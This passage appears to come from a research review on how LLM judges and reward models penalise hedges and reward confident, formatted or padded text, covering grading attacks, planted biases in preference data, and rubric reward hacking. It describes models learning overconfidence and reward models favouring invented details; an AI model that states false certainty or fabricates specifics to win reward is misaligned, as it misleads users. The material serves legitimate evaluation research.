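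Other research also finds a small difference between women and men. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies with 3,502 participants. For hedges, the difference was 0.15 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen woman would hedge more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time. For openings such as "I'm not sure if this is right", it was 0.33, so a grader that reacts mainly to those could do more harm. Across all kinds of tentative language, the difference was 0.28 in laboratories but 0.09 elsewhere, where it was not statistically significant.

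Job interviews may not follow the general pattern. *Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*, a bachelor's essay from Stockholm University, compared men and women in 40 interviews on five features, including hedges and boosters, and found no significant difference in most of the features. The topic may also matter. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* reports that Nicholas Palomares found no gender difference in tentativeness in emails about neutral subjects such as restaurants, but that people became more tentative when a topic did not fit their gender. If women see software engineering as such a topic, an average over many kinds of interview would understate how much they hedge in software engineering interviews.

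The evidence is mixed on whether non-native speakers hedge more or less than native speakers. In *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse*, people who spoke English as a lingua franca hedged more often than native speakers of English or Chinese. But Johansen, in *Hedging in spoken conversations by Norwegian learners of English*, notes that language learners tend to underuse hedges. Grammar may be a greater risk for non-native speakers than hedging. When Kharchenko and colleagues removed words such as "the" and "a" from the interview answers, four of the seven models gave the two versions significantly different scores, though the paper gives no effect sizes.

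The penalty can be unfair to individuals even when the gender gap is small. Anyone who hedges as often as the candidates in the benchmark could lose two-thirds of a point, and comparing average scores for women and men would hardly reveal it.

### When an employer may value directness

One of the benchmark's ten categories is "Verbal Communication", and the prompt asks for ratings of clarity in every category, so a model that takes off a mark for a vague answer may be following its instructions. An employer who needs someone to brief customers or manage an outage has good reason to want clear recommendations and can make directness a criterion.

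A penalty for hedging is harder to defend when the interviewer can check whether the answer is correct, as with an explanation of Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time grows. A hedge can also be the most accurate wording. Kharchenko and colleagues found that, when the question was where the candidate would be in five years, DeepSeek R1 gave a 2 to an answer beginning "I hope to grow my skills" and labeled it vague, although nobody can be certain about the future.

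Candidates' descriptions of their own skills are the most difficult case. The second debiasing prompt tells models to treat "I know how to use Python and SQL" and "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL" as equal. Many employers would infer a difference in skill, and they may be right if candidates choose their words to match their ability. But the wording is weaker evidence of skill if some people hedge out of courtesy. Leaper and Robnett interpret women's greater use of tentative language as a sign of sensitivity to others rather than a lack of assertiveness. A short coding test would give better evidence than either phrase.

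Employers who value directness could score it once, separately from technical knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B's comments suggest that a single overall rating lets the style of an answer influence judgements of competence. The paper reports only averages, not results for each of the ten categories, so it is unclear whether the penalty was concentrated in "Verbal Communication" or also affected technical questions.

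### Extra words and short-answer graders

The idea that superficial wording can mislead an automated grader is older than LLM judges. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, shuffled the words of real short answers and found that grading systems accepted up to 60% of the shuffled versions. These systems evidently relied more on the right words being present than on the answer's meaning.

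Filighera and colleagues (2022), in *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, made a subtler change by inserting adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers. Graders built on BERT and T5, two earlier language models from Google, then accepted more of these answers, and their accuracy fell by 10 to 22 percentage points. The extra words did not fool human graders. The attack searched for words that would get wrong answers accepted, so an ordinary adverb would probably have a smaller effect. By contrast, adding a hedge or, in many cases, any marker at all made EMBER's LLM judges accept *fewer* wrong answers.

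Connectives may have had a similar effect on early essay-grading programs. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite a 2002 study of one such program, e-rater, as evidence that phrases such as "on the other hand" could have an outsized influence on scores. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which repeating a whole response raised the score a more modern system gave it by 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

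Walsh and Ivan tested whether an LLM-based system had the same weakness. Their system scores a test of personal and professional skills, in which students explain how they would handle a difficult situation, such as two friends arguing over a group project. They added text to 545 responses and had the system score them again from 1 to 5. Cohen's d expresses the change in score as a number of standard deviations.

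| Added text | Average length (words) | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| Name of the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Summary of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| The whole response again | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |

Naming the skill or summarising the situation barely changed the average score, although the summary made responses 77% longer. Repeating the response lowered the score. Only the stock phrase raised it, and that phrase has some relevant content, a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner".

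### Why that system resisted padding

The system's design may explain much of this. An LLM first looks for specific features in the response, which depend on the skill that the question tests. For collaboration, these include suggesting ways to resolve a conflict. A regression model then combines the features into a score, using weights that Walsh and Ivan fitted to trained people's ratings of 26,571 responses.

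A summary of the situation adds words but no suggestion, so the second stage gives it no extra credit. In the hiring benchmark, by contrast, the model gave an overall rating directly, so any impression the answer made could affect the rating. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Walsh and Ivan paired responses with the wrong questions, the average score fell to 2.38 if the new question tested the same skill and to 1.69 if it tested a different one, so the system was responding to features that mattered for the particular question.

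However, Walsh and Ivan did not have the same LLM score the responses directly, so the robustness could also come from the model. They used versions of GPT-5, which are far more capable than the models in the hiring benchmark. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

Writing style had some effect on the system's scores. Walsh and Ivan used GPT-5 mini to rewrite the responses in simpler or more complex language. The average score was 2.89 for the simplest versions, written at about a third-grade reading level, and 3.22 for the most complex, written at about a first-year university level. They emphasise that smaller changes in reading level made little difference, but the 0.33-point gap between the extremes was half the average hedging penalty in the hiring benchmark, which also used a five-point scale. The rewriting may have removed some content, since the simplest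 versions were about 12 words shorter than the originals.

The study did not test hedges, and resistance to padding may not carry over to them, because a hedge can modify a suggestion that padding would leave intact. If a student changes "I would hold a group meeting" to "I might perhaps hold a group meeting", the LLM in the first stage has to classify whether that still counts as a plan. Adding hedges to the 545 responses would be an easy way to test this.

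### Other tests of LLM exam graders

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), inserting irrelevant words into students' short answers lowered an LLM grader's accuracy, while paraphrasing the answers made little difference. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy the most. But the paper's examples of rejected answers include replacements that changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so some rejections were justified. Datta and Baitalik traced part of their apparent hedging penalty to the same kind of problem.

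The subject of the exam may affect scores more than the kind of stylistic change. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: in informal language, in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and with grammar errors. Two models, instructed not to penalise style, graded all the versions from 1 to 10.

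| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six of these penalties were statistically significant, but in mathematics and programming only one of the 12 penalties was. A grader can see that x = 4 is correct even if the student writes "boom" before it, but an argumentative essay has no single correct answer to check against. Rewriting an essay in slang may also weaken its argument, so some of the penalty could be deserved. Jadhav and colleagues did not test hedges, but the difference between subjects fits EMBER's finding that wording mattered more when the judge had less other information to use.

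The instruction to ignore style did not prevent these penalties, just as the instruction to ignore hedges barely helped in the hiring benchmark. Other instructions can have a large effect. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM graders on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, using 171 combinations of models and settings. The tone of the instructions did little harm, but two sentences about withholding credit did a lot. One of them, "never give partial credit", alone made two of three models stop grading altogether.

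The average error with the best combination was 1.64 points out of 35, compared with a difference of 2.61 between two human graders. This accuracy does not rule out a penalty for hedges. If one student in ten lost two points for writing "I think", the average error would rise by at most 0.2 points and stay well below the difference between the human graders.

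## Training experiments and what they show about RLHF

A grader that penalizes hedges takes the same amount off a job applicant's or student's score each time. In training, the effect builds up because developers keep adjusting the model toward whatever the grader scores highly. In theory, a preference so weak that it decides only 55% of comparisons can remove most of a model's hedges. Experiments on stated confidence and text formatting show that training can enlarge small biases in this way, although none of them counted phrases such as "I think". A reward for avoiding errors may have the opposite effect and teach a model to hedge everything.

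### How training enlarges a small penalty

Developers rarely let a model chase the reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. The policy π then maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

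For any single prompt, this has an exact solution. Making an answer more likely brings in its reward but costs more the further its probability has already risen, so the net gain from a little extra probability is r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), apart from a constant. At the optimum this must be equal for all answers, since otherwise the policy could do better by shifting probability from one answer to another. Solving for π gives

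π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose that each answer has a plain and a hedged version, and that the hedged one scores δ lower. Everything else cancels:

odds of hedging after training = odds before training / exp(δ/β)

If the reference model hedges 30% of its answers, the odds are 0.43. With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, training divides them by exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are 0.058, so the trained model hedges about 5.5% of its answers. A δ of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% win rate for plain text, roughly as in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues audited. The result depends heavily on β:

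| β | Hedged answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20.6% |
| 0.2 | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% |

The calculation assumes that the penalty is the same for every answer, that hedged and plain answers are otherwise equally good, and that training runs all the way to the optimum, though real training stops earlier. It also assumes that the model hedges 30% of the time on every prompt, which is unlikely for a model that hedges when it is unsure. If it instead hedges 90% of its answers to a hard quarter of the prompts and 10% of its answers to the rest, the average is still 30%. The formula then gives 55% on the hard prompts and 1.5% on the others, for an average of 15%, so a larger share of the hedges survives where the model used them most.

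Some developers train in rounds and reset the reference model after each one, which lets the model drift further from where it started. If the model initially had a 30% chance of hedging on every prompt, three rounds with the same δ and β would divide the odds of a hedge by exp(2) three times, leaving hedges in about 0.1% of answers.

Best-of-n has no KL penalty. If a plain answer always beats a hedged one, a hedged answer can win only when all n candidates are hedged. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being hedged, the probability of this with n = 4 is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Only the ranking matters, so a hedging penalty of 0.01 would have the same effect as a larger one if the candidates were otherwise equal.

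They rarely are, so 0.8% is a worst case. If a hedged answer still wins 45% of the time against plain ones, best-of-2 would choose a hedged answer 28% of the time, compared with 9% if it always lost. A slight preference therefore does little harm in a small best-of-n, but it can remove most hedges during reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty.

### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed this process from reward model to trained policy. They studied confidence expressed as a number rather than in words, using a prompt that asks the model to end its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10.

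The first experiment used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, to compare public models before and after preference training. The models gave a range of scores before this training and mostly high scores after it.

To test whether reward models could be responsible, they added random confidence scores to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. High scores ran from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the models rewarded the worse answer more highly much more often than they did without confidence scores.

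This fails the calibration standard, though Fein and colleagues' later test of confidence labels gave a milder result for some newer reward models.

### Two changes to the training

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Neither needs an answer key.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each pair of answers becomes four texts, because the better and the worse answer each appear with high and with low confidence. The extra training minimises

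−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to confidence. It trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on better answers, and the reverse on worse ones, as the calibration standard requires. The loss doesn't compare the better answer with the worse one, so it can only adjust a reward model that can already rank answers. After the adjustment, the reward model scored low confidence above high confidence on the worse answers, and its ranking of answers without confidence scores hardly changed.

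The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average Δ of recent rewards. With the paper's settings, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula simplifies to r = Δ + 2s · (r̂ − Δ), so stated confidence works like a stake in a bet. If the average is 1, an answer worth 2 earns 3 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence. An answer worth 0 earns −1 at full confidence and 1 at zero.

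This bet rewards overconfidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below, its expected reward rises with s, so the model does best to claim 100% confidence. Under the Brier score, it would do best to state 60%. The running average also mixes different prompts, although reward scores are only safely comparable within one prompt. The model would therefore learn to state low confidence on a kind of question that always receives low scores, even when its answers are right.

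### Effects on calibration and answer quality

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts and tested them on six question sets. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. They also scored how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

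The table gives simple averages across the six datasets for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Calibration error (points) | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 42.6 | 0.551 | 51.5% |
| PPO, no confidence prompts | 41.1 | 0.545 | 54.1% |
| PPO, confidence prompts | 45.9 | 0.506 | 53.8% |
| PPO-M | 37.5 | 0.556 | 54.4% |
| PPO-C | 33.4 | 0.542 | 53.6% |

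The third row shows the effect of a biased reward most clearly. In this run, some of the prompts asked for a confidence score, and the original reward model graded the results. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the trained model was right 10.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 89.5 points. These figures add up to 100, as they would if the model claimed complete confidence in every answer. On the other five datasets, the sum is between 98.8 and 100. The model had apparently learned to give the top confidence score nearly every time, so its scores no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

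Ordinary PPO, without any confidence prompts, did not have this effect. The paper says PPO worsened calibration, but in these results it slightly reduced the average calibration error, partly because accuracy rose. For Mistral 7B, calibration was worse on most datasets, but by less than two points. The evidence that RLHF produces overconfidence is therefore much stronger when training includes prompts for confidence scores and rewards high ones.

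Both corrections reduced the error without much loss of accuracy. Leng and colleagues highlight GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, where PPO-M lowered the error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7. But neither corrected model was much better than the original at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C seems to have gained mainly by lowering confidence on right and wrong answers alike, and it still left an average gap of 33 points.

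Answer quality changed little with either correction. On MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 out of 10 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical queries, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, in the same order. For Mistral 7B, both corrections scored slightly higher than ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, and PPO-C also scored higher on Arena-Hard.

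A third version applies the same idea to DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When Mistral 7B answered directly, this version reduced its calibration error from 29 to 10 points on TruthfulQA and from 18 to 5 on CommonsenseQA, though the error rose slightly on SciQ, a set of science questions. Unlike the PPO corrections, it also clearly improved separation on several datasets, for example from 0.53 to 0.72 on GSM8K with reasoning.

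PPO-C depends on deleting the confidence statement before scoring, which is much easier when the statement is a number at the end of an answer, such as "Confidence: 8", than when it is a hedge within a sentence, such as "the treaty was probably signed in 1648". No one has tested whether either correction would protect verbal hedges. A model could learn to accurately report a confidence of 4 out of 10 when asked and still write unhedged prose.

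### A parallel case: bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, the most detailed study of how a small bias spreads, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) planted a formatting bias in preference data and traced it into the finished model. They first removed every example with the format being tested, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. They trained reward models on the mixture.

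They tested each reward model on 200 minimal pairs per format. The table shows how often it preferred the formatted version.

| Share of planted pairs | Bold wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. These were enough to raise the win rate for lists by 20 points.

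The planted pairs were unusually effective for training because they differed only in format. In ordinary preference data, a hedged answer and a plain one also differ in content, and raters do not all prefer the same style, so the same number of ordinary pairs would probably have a weaker effect. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a part of the data too small for anyone to notice in an overall audit.

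Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to train a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. For this stage they planted more data, 0.7% for bold and 1.4% for lists.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

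After three rounds of DPO, the odds of bold text were about a hundred times higher than at the start, compared with twelve times higher after DPO on one batch. The number of answers scored was the same for both, so the difference comes from the rounds. With one batch, the reward model ranks only answers from the starting model, which uses little bold text. In later rounds, it ranks answers from a model that already uses more, and the reference model changes too.

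The planted bias may not be the only cause of the drift toward bold text. Other researchers had trained a public model from the same starting point, also with DPO in rounds but with a different reward model and no planted pairs. That model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, so naturally occurring preferences can evidently produce the same drift. A control run with an unbiased reward model would have shown how much the planted pairs added.

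Best-of-n had a smaller effect. With answers from a different version of Llama 3 8B, the doubly biased reward model raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew to 256. Best-of-8 would have reached 99% if bold answers always beat plain ones and every prompt had the same chance of producing bold text. This worst-case formula greatly overstates the effect because other differences between answers also affect the score, and some prompts hardly ever produce bold text.

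A benchmark with a similarly biased judge can also make the drift look like progress. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of the minimal pairs. Over the three rounds of DPO, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, while its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 76.9% to 80.5% and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell slightly. The model may have become more helpful, but we can't tell from this judge's scores how much of the gain came from formatting.

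Zhang and colleagues tested one feature that is closer to a discourse marker, an affirmative opening such as "Sure". GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with it 88.75% of the time, but three of the other six models they tested preferred them less than a third of the time. Training can easily make a model use whatever wording a reward model scores higher, because changing an opening or deleting "I think" is easier than improving an answer. Repeating the bold-text experiment with hedges would test the link directly and need only a few hundred planted pairs.

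### When hedging pays

By the same calculation, if a hedge instead raises the reward by 0.2 and β = 0.1, a model that hedged 30% of its answers before training hedges 76% of them afterward.

*ClaimDiff-RL* gives a reason to expect that penalizing errors can reward hedging. Its judge lists the differences between a model's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and lowers the reward for each error. If an awning is orange, a caption that calls it red loses reward, but "possibly red" is harder to fault, and "red or orange" is harder still.

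The method has a penalty on excess hedges, and it also instructs the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite statement. The instruction is the better test because it depends on what the image shows. The penalty only counts phrases, so it would also apply to a caption of a blurred photograph in which many details are uncertain.

The paper's clearest evidence is about the related tactic of saying less. When the judge gave each caption an overall score, the captions became much shorter during training. Invented details became rarer, but the captions left out more of what was in the image. In the version without a reference caption, the model's score for counting objects on a public benchmark fell from 44.1 to 31.1. Rewarding the model for each comparison with the reference raised the score to 49.8 instead.

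A reward for accuracy that does not penalize missing information thus encourages the model to be cautious, either by dropping claims or by weakening them. The reward models in the previous experiments, which could not check claims, had the opposite effect because they rewarded high confidence.

### Written rules about hedging

Many developers now get the reward from an LLM judge that follows a written rubric. A rubric can turn a preference about tone into an explicit rule, which outsiders can read if the developer publishes the rubric.

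According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer. It ranks its responses in pairs against several rubrics. Under one rubric, a response should give "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice. Others are meant to prevent reward hacking, for example by forbidding compliments to the user at the start of a response.

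Moonshot acknowledges that this system may favour confident, assertive responses even to ambiguous questions. It says the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", so K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. But the rules listed in the same appendix ban only compliments and explanations of why a response is good. Either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the rule against explanations broadly enough to cover hedges.

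The training algorithm could compound the effect. For each response, it minimises the square of

r(y) − r̄ − τ · log(π(y)/π_old(y))

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. The expression is zero when π(y) = π_old(y) · exp((r(y) − r̄)/τ), which has the same exponential form as the KL solution, with τ in the place of β. But π_old is the previous version of the policy, not a fixed reference model. If the critic marks down hedges in every round, their odds can fall again in every round.

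Moonshot does not report how often K2 hedges or how well its wording matches its accuracy, so the size of the effect is unknown. Other parts of the training may offset it. The critic keeps learning from tasks with verifiable answers, and a separate judge checks for factual claims that the context doesn't support. Expressions of doubt would often be warranted, because K2 answered only 31% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

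More recent rubric methods differ in what they discourage. *Rubricon* (2026) includes a prompt for finding weak criteria, including any that reward "epistemic hedging" over useful analysis. Its example of a bad criterion is "Labels any assumed values as assumptions", and its suggested replacement rewards stating the assumed value and using it consistently. The replacement discourages empty answers, but it gives no credit for telling readers which figures are assumptions, which they need to know. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against the opposite fault by instructing its reference judges not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty".

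*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows how a rubric that requires an answer can reward dishonesty. It uses questions that the supplied evidence can't settle, and tests whether automatically generated rubrics favour a dishonest answer over an honest one. In one case, the evidence included no trials of whether a treatment prevents infection. The generated rubric gave full credit for a probability of 0.0%, treating the absence of trials as proof of a zero chance. A model trained on that rubric would get a higher reward for inventing a figure than for admitting that nobody had measured it.

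### How the reward decides the direction

The four invented scoring schemes below show how the pressure depends on the reward. The last column gives the best strategy for a model that accurately estimates how likely each of its answers is to be right.

| Scheme | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, plain | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge for hedging | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | Never hedge |
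| Only plain errors count | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Always hedge |
| Hedged answers score zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Hedge below 50% |
| Hedging lowers the stakes | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 | Hedge below 67% |

Under the first scheme, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average when plain and p − 0.2 when hedged, so hedging always lowers the expected score. Under the second, a plain answer scores 2p − 1 on average and a hedged one scores p, so hedging never lowers it. In both cases, the model's wording no longer depends on the model's confidence, so it stops carrying information.

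The third scheme matches the rewards in *TruthRL* if the grader treats a hedged answer as an uncertain response. It makes hedges informative but gives a hedged answer no credit for being correct. The fourth scheme gives that credit, and it is the only scheme that keeps all four kinds of answer in the strict order that the ordering standard suggests.

But the last two schemes work only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. That is realistic for mathematics and questions with an answer key, but much less so for the open-ended requests that make up most of a chatbot's work. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedges almost regardless of whether they had ranked the answer correctly, so in practice they are close to the first scheme.

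## Automated bias searches and adversarial tests

Most experiments so far began with a list of phrases. The EMBER team tested 20 hedges and 20 boosters, and Fein and colleagues tested a single hedged opening. Such tests can only measure the effects of phrases that researchers thought to include. Automated searches instead have a language model suggest what to test. One search of a leading reward model found some surprising biases but none about hedges, even though Fein and colleagues had found a heavy penalty for hedges in what is probably the same model. The search used an LLM judge as its standard, so it could not detect a bias that the judge shared.

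### Learning from a judge's mistakes

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for unknown biases in LLM judges, starting from seven known ones. A larger "teacher" model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to include a feature that judges are known to favour. The judge under test then chose an answer and explained its choice. The teacher read the explanations for the wrong choices and suggested what else might have misled the judge.

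The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models within four rounds. One was a preference for answers that exactly match a reference, even when other answers are equally correct. This resembles Datta and Baitalik's explanation for why GPT-4o-mini preferred direct answers to hedged ones.

Lai and colleagues report that neither added length nor altered answers explains the effects. But the number of biases they found is unreliable. Their method accepts any feature that raises the judge's error rate on a test set, however slightly, so a feature with no real effect would pass about half the time.

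### A search for biases in a reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, set a stricter test. They define an *attribute* as a plain-language description of a feature that a text either has or lacks, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". To test an attribute, a language model adds it to existing responses while changing as little else as possible. This gives two measurements:

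- R(A) is the average change in reward when a response gains attribute A.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the response with A, counting ties as half.

The attribute is a bias if the reward model favours it (R(A) > 0) and the judge does not (J(A) < 0.5). Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge, in place of human raters.

The search ran separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories:

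1. Six open models answered prompts on the topic, and the reward model scored the answers.
2. A language model compared high- and low-scoring answers to the same prompt and suggested attributes that might explain the difference.
3. Over several rounds, the researchers measured R and J for each attribute, kept the most promising ones and had a language model write variations of them.
4. They tested the finalists on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting. They then removed duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable, and tested the rest on another unseen set.

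The strangest result was that extra spaces between words raised the reward by 0.91, although the judge preferred the extra spaces in only 22% of pairs. A researcher listing likely biases would probably not have thought of this one. The finding began with a typo in one of the sampled answers, which led the language model to suggest "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute. Those errors lowered the reward (R = −0.40), and repeated words lowered it more (−0.76).

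The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search produced 17 candidates across seven topics, and ten passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge.

None of the 17 was a booster or a connective, and none was a hedge in the usual sense. The closest was a sentence about "what would change my view" in answers to political questions, which signals openness to doubt. Another candidate, for questions about made-up events, was an unsourced quotation from a named official.

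Wang and colleagues followed up on this by adding specific invented details to answers about such events. This raised the average reward by 2.52 points, which in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a 93% chance of beating the original answer. The judge preferred the answers with invented details in only 16% of pairs. The details are false claims rather than markers, but the result shows that a reward model can favour answers that appear knowledgeable even when there is nothing to know.

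### Using one model to audit another

The search's definition of a bias may explain why it didn't find the penalty for hedges. Suppose the attribute is "states the answer without a hedge". The reward model favours it, so R is positive. But if the judge also prefers answers without hedges, J is above 0.5 and the search discards the attribute. All five of EMBER's judges marked down hedges, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores to cautious versions of research papers, so the search's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may well share the preference.

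Other parts of the design also made hedges hard to find. The standard instructions required the rewriting models to preserve each response's style and tone, which conflicts with adding or removing a hedge. None of the 20 topics consisted of short factual questions like those Fein and colleagues used. In a separate check with artificial biases, the search was best at suggesting attributes that some of the sampled answers had and others lacked, so a marker that the sampled models rarely use would be hard to find.

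The search could also report a bias where none exists, if a reward model sensibly favoured a hedge on a doubtful answer and the judge did not. The manual review at the end could catch this error, but it could not recover a real bias that the search had already discarded.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and well aligned, because the biases they found are ones people would also dislike. That is reasonable for extra spaces but not for hedges, which many capable judges mark down. A search for hedging biases could do without a judge by using answers already known to be right or wrong and looking for phrases that make a reward model violate the ordering standard.

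### JudgeBiasBench: a more confident wrong choice

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, goes back to a fixed list but tests LLM judges and reward models on the same material. It covers 12 biases in four groups:

- *Superficial quality* covers length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery or agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete detail.
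- *Context* covers claims about majority opinion and a phrase between the two answers that suggests second thoughts.
- *Presentation* covers the order of the answers.
- *Diversity* covers mentions of the writer's gender or race.

Assertiveness is the category closest to hedges and boosters. Emotional tone also concerns wording. The phrase that suggests second thoughts resembles a discourse marker, but it isn't part of either answer. No category covers connectives.

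The assertiveness test began with 500 pairs of answers, each with one answer that people had preferred. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the better answer to be less assertive and the worse one to be more assertive. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the better answer was still better, and 351 pairs passed. The main measure is the share of a grader's correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting. The table shows this share for ten of the 18 graders.

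| Grader | Type | Choices that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose model | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | General-purpose model | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | General-purpose model | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose model | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | General-purpose model | 35.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Judge trained for grading | 43.8% |
| Prometheus-7B | Judge trained for grading | 68.4% |
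| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Reward model | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 21.6% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 28.1% |

The rate averaged 16% for the seven general-purpose models, 18% for the seven reward models, and 46% for the four judges trained specifically for grading. The training seems to matter more than the type of grader. Selene-1-Mini had a rate of 43.8% and Skywork-V2-Llama-8B had a rate of 6.3%, although both started from Llama 3.1 8B.

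The low rate for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B may be compatible with the heavy penalty that Fein and colleagues found, though the two seem to conflict. Making an answer less assertive may only mean deleting "undoubtedly", which leaves a plain statement rather than a hedged one. A reward model that penalises doubt but doesn't reward emphasis could therefore do well on this test. Because the rewriting changed both answers at once, the results can't separate a penalty for doubt from a reward for emphasis.

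The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro may also hide some of the bias. It removed pairs in which the rewriting had reversed the quality of the answers, but it would also have removed any pair in which the confident tone led Gemini to prefer the worse answer. The remaining pairs may therefore exclude the examples most likely to mislead a strong judge.

### Training graders to resist the biases

Zhou and colleagues also trained graders to resist these biases. GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that emphasised features such as an assertive tone, and the graders learned to prefer the original good answer. The researchers trained LLM judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct choices, and trained reward models with a loss that raises the good answer's score above those of all the bad ones.

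The table compares this training with ordinary training without such examples. The first three columns of results cover all the biases that apply to each grader. JudgeBench is a separate test of general accuracy.

| Grader and training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Choices that became wrong | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
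| Qwen2.5-7B judge, bias-aware | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
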